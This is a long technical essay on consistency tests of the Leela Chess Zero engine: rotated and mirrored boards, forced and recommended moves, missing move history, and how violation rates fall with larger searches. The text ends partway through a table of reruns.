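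Running Leela's conversion tool on a copy of network 807785 would show which format it uses, since the tool prints the format stored in a network file. lczerolens' *Convert Official Weights* shows the tool's output for Maia-1100, a network that imitates human players and uses the classic 112-grid format.

The violation rates also make it likely that network 807785 didn't use a canonical format. If it had, the eight orientations of each random board would have had the same input. The mirroring results show that Leela's search rarely produced different scores when the input was almost the same, so a violation rate of 20.2% would be surprising. However, the search may have been less stable on random positions than on positions from master games.

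### Training on reflected positions

Another remedy is to leave the input alone and train the network on several orientations of each position. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) explains that DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned from all eight orientations of each Go position, since the rules of Go are the same in every direction. Its successor AlphaZero, which the paper introduced, did not, because the rules of chess and shogi are asymmetric and DeepMind wanted one method for all three games. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) notes that AlphaZero didn't use the symmetries even when it played Go. Leela follows AlphaZero's design, so it started without this kind of training.

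For chess, the extra data would be limited. A position with castling rights has no usable rotation or reflection. Without castling rights, a position with pawns has one and a pawnless position has seven. Whoever prepares the data must also transform the recommended moves, since a rook move to h1 may become a move to a1 on the rotated board.

The network would need more time to train on the larger set and would still have to learn each orientation separately. Training would push the scores of equivalent boards closer together but wouldn't guarantee that they match. The effect on ordinary play might also be small, because most games are decided before all the pawns are gone.

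Choosing a single orientation avoids some of this work. In Jahn's engine, Leorik, a network without such a rule has to learn the same patterns twice, once on each side of the board. Jahn changed the engine to reflect the board from left to right whenever the king is on files e to h. The engine then searched about 10% fewer positions per second, because it had to redo a large calculation each time the king crossed the middle. But its evaluations became more accurate, and it gained about 20 rating points overall.

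Those figures may not carry over to Leela. The slowdown comes from a feature of NNUE networks, which save time by updating an earlier calculation after each move. Castling is also less of a problem for Leorik than it would be for Leela, whose network receives castling rights as input. A reader of the thread pointed out that a reflected position could have a king on the wrong square that was still able to castle, and Jahn replied that NNUE networks usually don't receive castling rights.

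The engine could also use symmetry while it plays. *Switchable Lightweight Anti-symmetric Processing (SLAP) with CNN Outspeeds Data Augmentation* (2023) notes that AlphaGo Zero randomly chose the orientation of each position it gave its network during its training games. This keeps one orientation from influencing every score in the same way, but it makes individual scores vary from run to run.

Averaging over all eight orientations would remove that variation. If f is the network's score for a pawnless board x, and g₁ to g₈ are the eight transformations, including the one that changes nothing, the average is

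F(x) = [f(g₁x) + f(g₂x) + … + f(g₈x)] / 8.

Rotating x only changes the order of the eight terms, so F(x) stays the same. But the network would have to evaluate eight boards for every pawnless position in the search. If each evaluation took as long as before, Leela could search only about an eighth as many of these positions in the same time.

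## Evaluations before and after forced and recommended moves

A canonical input format would give most rotated and reflected boards matching evaluations, but it wouldn't help with the forced-move and recommended-move checks. Those checks compare the positions before and after a single move, so the network evaluates two different arrangements of pieces whose scores should still match.

### Positions with one legal move

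Suppose Black has a king on h8, a rook on a2 and pawns on g7 and h6. White has a king on g1, pawns on g2 and h2, and a rook on e8 that has just given check. No black piece can capture the rook or block the check, and the rook also covers g8, so the king must go to h7.

Every continuation of the game passes through the position with the king on h7. Black's prospects are therefore the same before and after the move, and only the player to move changes. If the first position is worth -0.10 to Black, the second must be worth 0.10 to White. The difference in evaluation is

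D = |q(before) + q(after)|,

which is 0 when the two scores are exact opposites. If Leela gave White 0.35 after the king move, D would be |-0.10 + 0.35| = 0.25.

Fluri and colleagues switched off the feature that lets Leela finish a search early, so Leela searched the full 400 nodes even when only one move was legal. With the feature on, the search could have ended almost at once in these positions and undermined this check by leaving the score based on very few nodes.

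### Positions with a choice

When there are several legal moves, the value of a position depends on the best of them. Write v(s) for the value of position s to the player to move, and s·a for the position after move a. Then

v(s) = max over all legal moves a of -v(s·a).

Playing the best move leaves the player's prospects unchanged, and a worse move lowers them. An engine that recommends the best move and scores both positions accurately should therefore give almost the same score before and after the move, once the sign is reversed because the opponent is now to move.

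Fluri and colleagues allow small differences between the evaluations in this check. With perfect play, every chess position is a win, a draw or a loss, so a score of 0.4 expresses uncertainty about which it is. The score has to reach 1, 0 or -1 by the end of the game, so it must change along the way. They estimate this unavoidable change to be on the order of 1/N per move, where N is the number of plies left in the game, and don't count such small discrepancies as failures.

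If Leela evaluates White's position at 0.4 and White wins 60 plies later, the score has to rise by 0.6, an average of 0.01 per ply. Even a rise from 0 to 1 would average 0.05 per ply, the lowest published threshold, only if it took 20 plies, or ten moves by each player. Steady drift would therefore cause few violations in positions with a long game ahead.

Scores rarely change so steadily, however, and a calculation suggests that 1/N is closer to a minimum than to a typical change. If an engine's scores are well calibrated, so that nobody can predict whether the next one will be higher or lower, the squares of the changes must on average add up to the variance of the result. For a position with a 35% chance of a win, a 50% chance of a draw and a 15% chance of a loss, q is 0.2 and the variance is 0.35 + 0.15 - 0.2², or 0.46. Spread over 60 plies, that is about 0.0077 per ply, so a typical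 change is the square root of this, about 0.09.

This figure shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, much more slowly than 1/N. A few big swings can account for most of it, so most moves may change the score by less than 0.09. Even a sensible engine with limited foresight would sometimes cross the lowest thresholds, because it gets more information as the game goes on.

Evaluations should change much less after a forced move. Before the move, the engine already spends nearly its whole search on the position that follows, so searching that position again after the move adds little information.

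### Violation rates with 400 nodes

Each check covered 400,000 positions from master games:

| Difference in evaluation | Forced moves | Recommended moves |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.05 | 6.3% | 19.5% |
| Above 0.1 | 0.4% | 2.6% |
| Above 0.25 | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| Above 0.5 | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| Above 0.75 | under 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Above 1.0 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

About one recommended move in five changed the score by more than 0.05, but most of these changes were small. The difference was above 0.1 in roughly 10,400 positions, above 0.25 in 800, and above 0.5 in 120. For forced moves, the corresponding numbers were about 1,600, 200 and 40.

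Recommended moves failed about three times as often as forced moves at the lowest threshold and more than six times as often at the next. Having a choice of moves probably explains some of this difference, but the forced-move positions are mostly checks, and they may also be sharper than an ordinary middlegame or already decided. A fairer comparison would use positions in which the player to move is in check and has two legal moves instead of one.

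Both rates are far above the 0.4% for mirrored positions at the lowest threshold. Mirroring hardly changes the network's input, but after a move the search starts from a different position and the engine takes the score from a different place in the tree.

### An average before the move and one reply after it

Since a position's evaluation is the score of its best move, a position with a forced move gets the score of its only move. That score is an average over the tree below the move, so it includes every reply the search tried, good or bad.

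After the forced move is played, it is the opponent's turn, and the position's evaluation is the score of the opponent's best reply. Weaker replies, which counted toward the evaluation before the forced move, no longer count. The two evaluations can therefore differ even if the network returns the same numbers in both searches.

Suppose Black has a forced move, after which the search looks at two replies by White. All scores are from White's side.

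| White's reply | Visits | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger reply | 300 | 0.30 |
| Weaker reply | 100 | -0.10 |

Before the forced move, the score is the average over both replies:

(300 × 0.30 + 100 × (-0.10)) / 400 = 0.20.

Afterwards it is the score of the stronger reply, 0.30. The difference is 0.10, although no output of the network has changed. (The full average also includes the network's first estimate of the position after the forced move, but that is only one value among about 400.)

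The gap equals the share of visits that went to other replies, multiplied by how far their average score lies below that of the best reply. Here that is 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10. With a quarter of the visits going to other replies, an average score just over 0.2 below that of the best reply is enough to cause a violation at the lowest threshold.

The same arithmetic makes this a poor explanation for large gaps. If a quarter of the visits went to weaker replies, a gap of 0.5 would require those replies to score 2.0 below the best reply. The best reply would have to be a certain win and the weaker ones certain losses, and the search would soon stop spending a quarter of its visits on them.

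This analysis follows from the definitions, but Fluri and colleagues didn't measure how many violations the effect causes. The settings that luk-s published with the experiments' code are consistent with the analysis. They make Leela print the average score and visit count of every candidate move, which are needed to score a position by its best move. The settings alone don't prove which of the printed figures the program recorded.

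The results could provide a test, because the effect should usually lower the score of the player who made the forced move slightly. The best reply normally scores above the average of all replies, so the opponent's score should tend to rise after the move. The published rates don't show the sign of the difference, but the authors released the positions with their scores, so anyone can count how often the player's score fell.

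Another way to remove the effect would be to compare the scores that the same move receives in the two searches. In the example, White's stronger reply already had a score of 0.30 in the search tree built before the forced move. Comparing that score with the reply's score in the new search would give a difference of 0.

The same shift affects recommended moves. Before the move, the score averages over all the replies to it, and afterwards it comes from the best reply. If both players kept following Leela's recommendations, each would seem to lose a little by moving, so the score from White's side would alternately fall and rise.

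The published test wouldn't reveal such a pattern, because it only compares the positions immediately before and after a single recommended move. A longer test that kept following the engine's recommendations could distinguish a steady drift from harmless changes that cancel out. Ten changes of 0.04 in the same direction would add up to 0.4, yet none of them would count as a violation in the published test.

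### A new search with a full budget

After the move, the engine starts a new search one ply further into the game. If the move is forced, a 400-node search before it has one node for the original position and 399 for the position after the move and its continuations. A 400-node search after the move has only one more node for that part of the game, so the two trees should be almost identical there if the network's inputs are the same.

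For a recommended move, the gain can be much larger, because before the move the engine divides its search among all the candidates. In the opening position described earlier, e4 had the most visits, but only 128 out of about 830. If White plays e4 and the engine searches again with the same total number of visits, all of them go to positions after e4, more than six times as many as before.

The new search can find replies that the old one missed, so its score should usually be more accurate. Part of the difference in evaluation therefore comes from what the extra search found. The recommended-move rates also fall at larger search budgets, which is consistent with this explanation.

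Choosing between moves adds a bias. Suppose two moves are both worth 0.10, but the first search scores one at 0.15 and the other at 0.05. The engine tends to recommend the move it has overrated. When it searches that move again with more nodes, the score is likely to fall towards 0.10. Economists call the same effect in auctions the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the prize.

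Forced moves don't have this bias, since the engine doesn't choose them for their scores. This may be one reason their violation rates are lower, though the published figures don't separate the effect of this bias from the effect of the extra search.

### When the earlier moves are missing

The network also receives the seven positions before the current one, and the two searches may supply them differently. The program from luk-s accepts either a database of complete games or a text file of FENs. Each line of the text file describes a single position, with the side to move and the castling rights, but not the moves that led to it.

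For the position after a forced or recommended move, what matters is how many real earlier positions the network receives in each search:

| What the engine receives | Real earlier positions in the first search | In the second search |
|---|---|---|
| The whole game both times | Up to 7 | Up to 7 |
| A bare position, then the same position plus the move | 1 | 1 |
| A bare position, then the new position on its own | 1 | 0 |
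| The whole game, then the new position on its own | Up to 7 | 0 |

The cases in the first two rows are harmless, because the network gets the same input for the same position in both searches. In the last two, the second search loses the record of the move just played. It is unclear from the published description of the program which row applies to the 2023 results.

Two tests from 2018 suggest that losing this record can matter a great deal. In *How Leela uses history planes*, Cooke (2018) described a game in which Cooke's program gave Leela only the current position, and Leela allowed Black to pin and win its queen with a bishop move to b4. When a standard chess interface also supplied the moves, Leela detected the pin and castled instead.

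Cooke then found that the network's policy gave the bishop move a probability of 19.3% with the game's history and 0.31% without it. Black had just moved a knight to c6, where it protected b4, and Cooke suspected that the network used recent moves to detect newly protected squares.

To test this idea, Cooke replaced the knight move with a pawn move that also protected b4. Again, the bishop move's probability was much higher with history (18.4%) than without (0.74%). When Black instead moved the knight to a square where it didn't protect b4, the probability was tiny with or without history. This is good evidence for Cooke's explanation of that position, though it comes from only three variations on one game.

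Other users in the thread argued about whether history should matter. One objected that the best move in a position doesn't depend on how the players reached it. Others answered that recent moves help guide the network's search, much as a human player first checks whether a piece can be recaptured. The objection is correct about a position's true value, apart from draws by repetition and the special rules for castling and en passant. But an engine with limited search might still benefit from the extra information, for the reason the others gave.

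The second test concerns the score. Leela Chess Zero's *CCCC Leela-Komodo event for 3rd place and Chess variants tournament!* (2018) describes a position with Black to move and a pawn attacking Black's queen. Given only the position, Leela did not respond to the threat for about 250,000 nodes and scored White roughly 17 pawns ahead. It then moved the queen, and the score swung to about two pawns in Black's favour. When also given the last two plies, Leela moved the queen from the start and never scored White ahead.

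By the conversion Leela used in 2019, those scores differ by more than 1.4 on the q scale. The post calls the position an exaggerated example, but adds that Leela did much worse on most test suites without history, and that one or two plies of history were about as good as the complete game. If that is still true, it should be fairly safe to give Leela a position with the last move, and riskier to leave the move out.

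Both tests used networks from 2018, so their figures may not apply to network 807785. By the end of 2019, the engine was also filling in missing boards by default. Errors as large as the one in the 2018 post were very rare in the 2023 results. Even if some positions lacked their history, this could have caused frequent differences of 0.05 between evaluations, but not frequent differences above 1.

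Leela's memory could hide some of the effect. The engine stores the network's outputs for up to 200,000 positions to avoid evaluating the same position twice. By default in 2019, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 options*, it looked up these outputs by the current position, not the moves that led to it. If one copy of the engine ran both searches without clearing its memory, the second search would reuse many outputs from the first, which the earlier moves had influenced.

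Another useful consistency check would test the effect of game history by comparing Leela's scores for the same position reached by different routes in two games, with the same castling rights and no repetitions. Any large difference would be an error. The comparison would involve neither a move nor a change to the board. Fluri and colleagues did not include such a check.

### A wrong score or a wrong move

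Unlike a forced move, a recommended move can be a mistake. No move can improve a player's true prospects, so if the score rises for the player who moved, at least one of the scores before and after the move must be wrong. If the score falls, the scores may be wrong or the move may be a mistake, as with the rook move Re8 that Leela recommended in a position from a master game.

Suppose White can win with a rook move but only draw with a king move. Leela recommends the king move and scores the position at 0.95. After the king move, it scores the new position at 0.02 from White's side. Both scores are nearly right, because White could win before the king move and can only draw after it, but Leela got the value of the king move wrong.

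Leela's evaluation of a position is its evaluation of the recommended move, so the 0.95 is the search's estimate of the result after the king move. The 0.02 is another estimate of the same result. At least one of them must be far off, whether or not White had a better move.

A recommended-move gap is weaker evidence than a forced-move gap of the same size because it doesn't show whether the engine misjudged the position or only the move. A small gap also has more harmless explanations, since the second search has many more nodes for the same line and the engine tends to choose moves it has overrated. The averaging effect, by contrast, applies to both checks. The 6.3% rate for forced moves is therefore a better guide to how often Leela's scores disagree for reasons other than the choice of move, even though that rate comes from unusual positions.

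The recommended-move check compares Leela's scores rather than the moves it recommends. The authors explained online that chosen moves would be a bad basis for a consistency check because two engines can evaluate a position very differently and still choose the same move. For example, one might score the position as winning for White and the other as a draw, while both recommend the only move that saves White's queen.

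If two moves score 0.201 and 0.200, a tiny change in either score can reverse the engine's choice. A test that compared moves would count this as a failure, although nothing important has changed, and would miss disagreements about who is winning when the chosen move stays the same. It would find nothing for forced moves, since every engine has to choose the same one.

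## How violation rates changed with the search budget

The violation rates given so far come from searches of 400 nodes. Fluri and colleagues also ran the recommended-move check with six other search budgets, from a single node to 3,200, on positions from master games:

| Difference in evaluation | 1 node | 100 nodes | 200 nodes | 400 nodes | 800 nodes | 1,600 nodes | 3,200 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
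| Above 0.05 | 53.9% | 31.5% | 26.8% | 19.5% | 12.8% | 10.5% | 6.5% |
| Above 0.1 | 32.9% | 7.7% | 4.7% | 2.6% | 1.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Above 0.25 | 11.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.06% | 0.03% |
| Above 0.5 | 3.2% | 0.07% | 0.04% | 0.03% | 0.02% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Above 0.75 | 1.2% | 0.03% | 0.02% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% | 0% |
| Above 1.0 | 0.5% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% | 0% |

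With one node, the engine evaluates only the current position and recommends the move the policy ranks first. The check then compares the network's estimates for two successive positions without any search. The estimates differed by more than 0.1 in about a third of positions. In one position out of 200 they differed by more than 1.0, so the estimates favoured one player before the move and the other after it.

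A search of 100 nodes removed most of these disagreements. The rate of disagreements above 0.1 fell from 32.9% to 7.7%, and the rate above 0.25 fell from 11.2% to 0.5%. Some of this improvement probably came from better moves rather than better scores, since a mistaken move can also cause a violation.

After that, the rate above 0.1 fell more slowly in percentage points but proportionally faster with each doubling of the node count. It fell by 25 percentage points over the first 99 extra nodes and by only 7 over the next 3,100. Each doubling cut it by about 20% on average between 1 and 100 nodes, and by about 42% between 100 and 3,200. The rates above 0.05 and 0.25 also fell faster per doubling after 100 nodes.

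### A nearly straight line on logarithmic axes

Fluri and colleagues plotted the rates with logarithmic scales on both axes, so that every doubling of the search covers the same distance. Apart from the single-node results, the points for each threshold lie close to a straight line. A straight line on such a plot is a power law,

R = C × n^(-k),

where R is the violation rate, n the number of nodes and C a constant. Taking logarithms gives

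log R = log C - k log n,

so k measures how steeply the line falls. If R₁ and R₂ are the rates at budgets n₁ and n₂, then

k = log(R₁ / R₂) / log(n₂ / n₁).

When the search grew eightfold, from 400 to 3,200 nodes, the rate of violations above 0.05 fell by a factor of 3, from 19.5% to 6.5%. That gives k = log 3 / log 8, or about 0.53. At that value of k, halving the rate takes about 3.7 times as many nodes, from 2^(1/k).

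| Difference in evaluation | Fall in the rate from 400 to 3,200 nodes | Exponent k | Extra search that halves the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.05 | 3 times | 0.53 | 3.7 times |
| Above 0.1 | 5.2 times | 0.79 | 2.4 times |
| Above 0.25 | about 6.7 times | 0.91 | 2.1 times |

The rate for differences above 0.05 clearly fell more slowly than the other two, but the data can't show which of those two fell faster. The exponents increase with the size of the disagreement, but the last one is calculated from rounded rates. A rate given as 0.2% could be anything from 0.15% to 0.25%, and 0.03% could be anything from 0.025% to 0.035%, so the rate could have fallen by a factor of 4.3 to 10, which puts k between 0.70 and 1.11. For differences above 0.1, rounding allows a k of 0.74 to 0.85, which lies inside that range. Measured from 100 nodes instead of 400, the three exponents are 0.46, 0.79 and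 0.81.

The small number of violations is less of a problem at these thresholds. If the researchers tested 400,000 positions at every budget, a rate of 0.03% is about 120 positions, and chance would typically change that count by about 11. Above a threshold of 0.5, there is too little data to fit a line. The zeros in the table don't prove that such failures never happen. If the true rate were one in 130,000, there would still be about a 5% chance of finding none in 400,000 positions.

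The lines are also not quite straight. At the lowest threshold, going from 400 to 800 nodes divided the rate by 1.5, the next doubling divided it by only 1.2, and the last one by 1.6. Rounding can't explain these differences. The power law also has to fail for very small searches, because extending the line for differences above 0.1 from 400 nodes back to a single node gives a violation rate of about 300%.

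The falling violation rate also makes the improvement look larger than it is, because many positions only moved from just above the 0.05 threshold to just below it. Between 400 and 3,200 nodes, the share of positions with a difference above 0.05 fell by two thirds, to 6.5%. At 400 nodes, the difference that 6.5% of positions exceeded must have been between 0.05 and 0.1, and interpolating between the published rates puts it near 0.075. That difference therefore fell by only about one third, to 0.05 at 3,200 nodes.

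In June 2023, before the run with 3,200 nodes, Fluri and colleagues wrote that four times the search only halved the number of failures. This fits the lowest threshold, where the June rate fell from 19.6% to 10.3%, but above 0.1 the rate fell from 2.5% to 0.9%, a factor of almost three. In October they wrote that eight times the search reduced failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. This reduction is larger because it covers one more doubling of the search and more than one threshold. The rates for 100 to 1,600 nodes had barely changed since June.

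### Board transformations at 400 and 1,600 nodes

Rotated and reflected boards seem to benefit less from extra search. Fluri and colleagues published rates for random boards at two budgets, which can be set beside the recommended-move rates at the same budgets:

| Difference in evaluation | Board transformations, 400 nodes | Board transformations, 1,600 nodes | Recommended moves, 400 nodes | Recommended moves, 1,600 nodes |
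|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.05 | 20.2% | 15.0% | 19.5% | 10.5% |
| Above 0.1 | 6.1% | 3.8% | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| Above 0.25 | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.06% |
| Above 0.5 | 0.09% | 0.05% | 0.03% | under 0.01% |

With 400 nodes, the checks for board transformations and recommended moves had almost the same violation rate at the lowest threshold. Quadrupling the search to 1,600 nodes removed about a quarter of the violations for board transformations and nearly half of those for recommended moves. For violations above 0.1, the reductions were 38% and 62%, respectively.

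This may be because the same network error can recur throughout one board's search tree and be absent from the rotated board's tree. A position without pawns never gains any, so rotating the board rotates every position in its tree, and the network may recognize an arrangement of pieces in one orientation but not in another. More search then averages over more positions with the same error. In the recommended-move check, both trees contain many of the same positions in the same orientation, so the network's errors in them largely cancel.

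The evidence for the difference itself is weaker than it looks in the table. The researchers tested 200,000 random boards at 400 nodes but only 50,000 at 1,600. That is enough for the two lower thresholds, where thousands of boards failed, but at the highest threshold the 0.05% failure rate represents only 25 of the 50,000 boards. The two checks also use different kinds of positions, and the board transformation rate is based on the largest of seven differences. The researchers tested only two budgets, which is too few to tell whether the rates change linearly.

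The June version of the paper also gave a very different result for random boards, with 3.7% above 0.05 and 1.0% above 0.1 at 1,600 nodes, compared with 19.1% and 6.2% at 400 nodes. By those figures, quadrupling the search budget cut violations by a factor of five or six, far more than it did for recommended moves. One possible explanation is that the June run compared each board only with its half turn, while the October run compared it with all seven transformations. The October figures are the ones to use, but because the conclusion reversed between versions, the experiment needs to be repeated with the same boards at both budgets.

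### Errors that search repairs quickly and slowly

Search works best when the network scores a position wrongly but would score the next one correctly. Suppose the network gives a move a high score because it does not account for a reply that wins a queen. After that reply, the queen is gone from the board, so the network's score reflects the loss once the search adds that position, and a few dozen nodes may be enough to reach it.

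Puzzles show how quickly this can happen. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* examined 8,648 puzzles that one of Leela's transformer networks gets wrong, although the right first move ranks highest at some intermediate layer. With search, the engine played the right move in this share of them:

| Search nodes | Right first move |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 8 | 53.7% |
| 32 | 78.3% |
| 128 | 92.0% |
| 800 | 97.8% |
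| 2,048 | 99.1% |

The network's value output explains much of the recovery. In 97% of these puzzles, it rated the player's winning chances higher after the right move than after the policy's preferred move. The search therefore only had to look one move ahead to find a reason to change its choice. Puzzles have a single clearly best line, so the search can't be expected to recover as quickly in a quiet middlegame.

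The researchers also ran the kind of search that Leela uses to produce its training data, which typically stopped after about 860 visits. It missed the solution in 49 puzzles. In most of these, the network scored the position after the winning move as lost, so the search gave that move too few visits to correct the score.

In endgames with few pieces, Leela's evaluations can be compared directly with the true results, which are known. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) describes a queen endgame in which one queen move wins and another only draws. The policy gave the drawing move 10.7% and the winning move 9.7%. But the value output was 0.35 for the position after the winning move and 0.01 for the position after the drawing move, and the winning move had the higher average value after only a few visits.

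In a second endgame, the problem was the value output, which scored a drawing king move at 0.91 and a winning one at 0.85. The average for the drawing move stayed ahead for 6,000 visits, and the engine switched to a winning move only at about 12,000. With a budget of 3,200 nodes, the engine would have played the wrong move.

The second case is hard because the error affects more than one position. If the network overrates a drawn endgame by 0.9, it will probably also overrate the similar positions one or two moves later. When a share s of the positions in a tree have the same error e, they contribute s × e to the error of the average. Going from 400 nodes to 3,200 doesn't change this contribution if s stays the same. The score improves only when the search gets deep enough to reach positions that the network judges correctly, or the end of the game.

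Some errors persist in far larger searches. *Impartial Games* (2022) reports one chess position in which Leela found a forced mate after 15 nodes, and another in which it couldn't find the winning line after more than a million. *Chess AI* (2021) gave Leela a famously difficult puzzle and 60 million nodes. Leela still missed the forced checkmate, because 92.5% of the positions it searched followed a different first move. Both papers report deliberate attempts to find weaknesses, so these cases show that such positions exist but not how common they are.

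A consistency check can easily miss this kind of error, because the scores before and after the move are both wrong by about the same amount. The fall from 19.5% to 6.5% therefore shows that the scores came closer to each other, but not that they became more accurate. Extra search also weakens two of the harmless causes of disagreement described earlier, the visits to weak replies and the choice of overrated moves.

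For that reason, violation rates and true error rates can fall at different speeds. Haque and colleagues counted moves that threw away a win or a draw. In endgames where each side has a king and a pawn, the policy alone made 20,884 such mistakes in 4.7 million positions, and a search with 400 visits made 423. In the winning positions, the error rate fell by a factor of about seven from 400 to 1,600 visits. Over the same range, violations above 0.1 in the recommended-move check fell by a factor of only 2.6. This comparison is limited because a search can often reach a promotion or a checkmate in such simple endgames, and because wrong moves and disagreeing scores are different measures.

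Like Leela's evaluations, Stockfish's change with more search. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025), a study of shuffled starting positions, found that most of the large advantages that appear in Stockfish's evaluations at a shallow search depth disappear at greater depths.

### Beyond 3,200 nodes

Leela searches much more in tournaments than it did in any of these tests. Leela Chess Zero lists the engine's settings for the Top Chess Engine Championship, one of the main computer chess events. In the 2024 final, Leela ran on two data-centre GPUs and could not end a search early until it had evaluated 300 batches of up to 160 positions. With full batches, that is 48,000 positions, or 15 times the largest budget in the consistency experiments. The hardware has since become faster. *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List* (Rebel, 2026) quotes the championship's description of its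 current server, which has eight RTX 5090 cards.

Extending the line for differences above 0.05 from 3,200 to 48,000 nodes gives a violation rate of about 1.6%. Using the gentler slope between 100 and 400 nodes gives 2.5%. Both figures are extrapolations, and the true rate could be outside that range. The rate might fall more slowly once the remaining violations come mostly from errors that the network repeats throughout the tree, or faster if the search begins to reach forced wins and draws.

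Work on the game of Hex gives another reason not to rely on a single straight line. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fitted the strength of an AlphaZero-style Hex program against the number of search nodes it used in play. The formula, a "broken" power law, joins several straight segments with smooth bends and can predict results beyond the fitted data. Six budgets between 100 and 3,200 nodes are too few to show where the next bend in Leela's curve might be.

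*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), the source of the Hex results, found that a player with twice its opponent's computing power won about two thirds of the games. Fluri and colleagues wrote online that they saw no way to estimate consistency from these predictions. A win rate compares two players, and a program can win more often without its own scores becoming more consistent.

The same study found that computing power used for training could substitute for computing power used for search. A better-trained Leela network might therefore reach the 3,200-node violation rates with fewer nodes. The 2023 experiments can't test this because they used only one network, 807785. That network is not among those Leela Chess Zero lists for the championship. The experiments also covered the full range of search budgets for only one check, so we don't know how violation rates for forced moves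 and mirrored positions change with more search. Forced moves would be especially useful to test because the engine can't choose a wrong one.

Researchers could run the checks at tournament budgets, but the computation required limits how many positions they could test. One search of 48,000 nodes takes about as much computation as 120 searches of 400 nodes, so the computation used for the original 400,000 positions would cover only about 3,300. If the straight-line trends held at that budget, around 50 of those positions would have a difference above 0.05 and only about two would have one above 0.1. A random sample of that size would therefore probably contain none of the severe contradictions.

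## The largest contradictions and a search designed to find them

Searching only 400 nodes per position let Fluri and colleagues test hundreds of thousands of positions, and more than 300 of them had a difference in evaluation above 0.5. These cases are the strongest evidence in the study, because when two scores should match, at least one must be wrong by at least half the difference between them.

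### The smallest error that a gap allows

The rule that at least one of two such scores is off by half their difference D or more has a short proof. Call the two evaluations a and b, with one sign reversed if the player to move has changed, and call the true value that the two positions share v. The gap can't exceed the two errors combined:

D = |a - b| ≤ |a - v| + |b - v|.

If both errors were below D/2, they would add up to less than D, which this line rules out.

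The bound holds whether the "true value" means the result under perfect play or the average result between two equally strong players, as long as it is the same for both positions. Under perfect play, v can only be 1, 0 or -1 (a win, a draw or a loss), so the larger error is usually more than D/2. For example, if Leela gives one board 0.7 and its rotation 0.1, D/2 is 0.3, but the first score is off by 0.7 if the position is a draw, and the second is off by 0.9 if it is a win. This standard is harsh, though, because it counts every score that reflects uncertainty as an error.

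For recommended moves, v is the value of the position after the move, so the bound applies even if the move is a mistake.

### A few hundred severe cases

Multiplying the published rates by the number of positions tested gives these counts:

| Check | Positions tested | Above 0.5 | Above 0.75 | Above 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 200,000 | about 180 | about 40 | under 20 |
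| Recommended moves | 400,000 | about 120 | about 40 | under 40 |
| Forced moves | 400,000 | about 40 | under 40 | under 40 |
| Position mirroring | 400,000 | under 40 | 0 | 0 |

The smaller counts are rough because the published rates are rounded. The 40 forced moves could really be 20 or 60.

Suppose Leela makes 30 moves in a game, using 400 nodes for each, in positions like those from the master games. At a rate of 0.03%, the chance that at least one of its moves has a gap above 0.5 is about 0.9%, or one game in 110. Not every such move would be a blunder, because a move can be good even when one of the scores is wrong.

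### The rotated board and the mirrored board

Fluri and colleagues published one striking example for each check. In the rotation example from their June version, Leela estimated White's chance of winning a position without pawns at 1% before the rotation and 71% after it.

These examples are in win probabilities, while the violation rates are in q. Rearranging the formula for win probability gives q = 2w + d - 1, so

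change in q = 2 × (change in w) + (change in d).

White's winning chance rose by 0.70, but the chance of a draw could have fallen by up to 0.99 or risen by up to 0.29, so the difference in evaluation was between 0.41 and 1.69. If Leela gave White almost no chance of losing on either board, the difference was about 0.70, with one score indicating a win for White and the other only a draw. The bound also applies to win probabilities, so at least one of the two estimates was off by 35 percentage points or more.

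This contradiction is mainly in Leela's scores. Players almost never reach such a position, and an engine can choose the right move even when its score is wrong. But a score of 1% on a winning board would suggest that the search had missed the winning line, in which case Leela might also have played the wrong move on that board and the right one on the other.

The authors chose a position from a real game for the mirroring example. In the October version, the winning chances in the rotation and mirroring examples changed by up to 69 points.

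None of the 400,000 mirrored positions had a difference in evaluation above 0.75. If the chance of a draw stayed the same, a rise of 0.69 in w would change q by 1.38, so to keep the change within 0.75, the chance of a draw would have to fall by at least 0.63. So if the mirrored pair was the one with the 69-point change, Leela evaluated the position as probably drawn on one board and probably won on the other.

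### The forced move and the losing rook move

In the forced-move example, Leela's estimate of the player's winning chances changed drastically after the only legal move. This error can't affect the forced move, but it could affect an earlier choice. Forced moves usually answer a check, and an engine deciding whether to give that check relies on its evaluation of the position that follows. The error can also mislead someone who uses Leela to study a finished game. A program that marks a mistake wherever the evaluation drops sharply would mark the forced move as a blunder, although the player had no alternative.

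The recommended-move example comes from a master-level game. With Black to move, Leela recommended Re8, which puts a rook on Black's back row, and estimated Black's winning chances at 68%. After the move, its estimate fell to 0%, because Re8 allows White an attack that ends in checkmate. An engine that followed this recommendation would lose to an opponent who found the attack.

If White can force mate, Black's true winning chance after Re8 is zero, so the first estimate was off by the full 68 points, twice the minimum error of 34 points given by the bound. The difference in evaluation would also be among the largest in the study. A certain loss has a q of -1, and a winning chance of 68% means that q was between 0.36 and 0.68, depending on how Leela divided the other 32% between draws and losses. The gap would be at least 1.36, and fewer than 40 of the 400,000 recommended moves had a gap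 above 1.0.

The selection rule suggests how a search can overlook a mate and find it one move later. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the network's policy gives White's mating reply a probability of 1%, and that the reply needs a U of 0.18 to overtake the replies that look better. With c = 1, an unvisited reply has U = 0.01 × √N, where N is the number of visits to the position after Re8. The search therefore first tries the mating reply when N reaches 324. If the search before the move uses only 250 of its 400 nodes on Re8, it ends without trying the mating reply. The search after the move uses all of its nodes on that position, so it reaches 324 visits and finds the mate.

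### Three examples on a home computer

The chess player who doubted that Leela was superhuman at these budgets also reran three examples from the authors' online presentation, using a similar version of the engine:

| Example | Result of the rerun |
|---|---|
| A mirrored pair | After about 12,000 nodes, a rook move to h4 for Black, or to h5 for White on the other board, was clearly winning |
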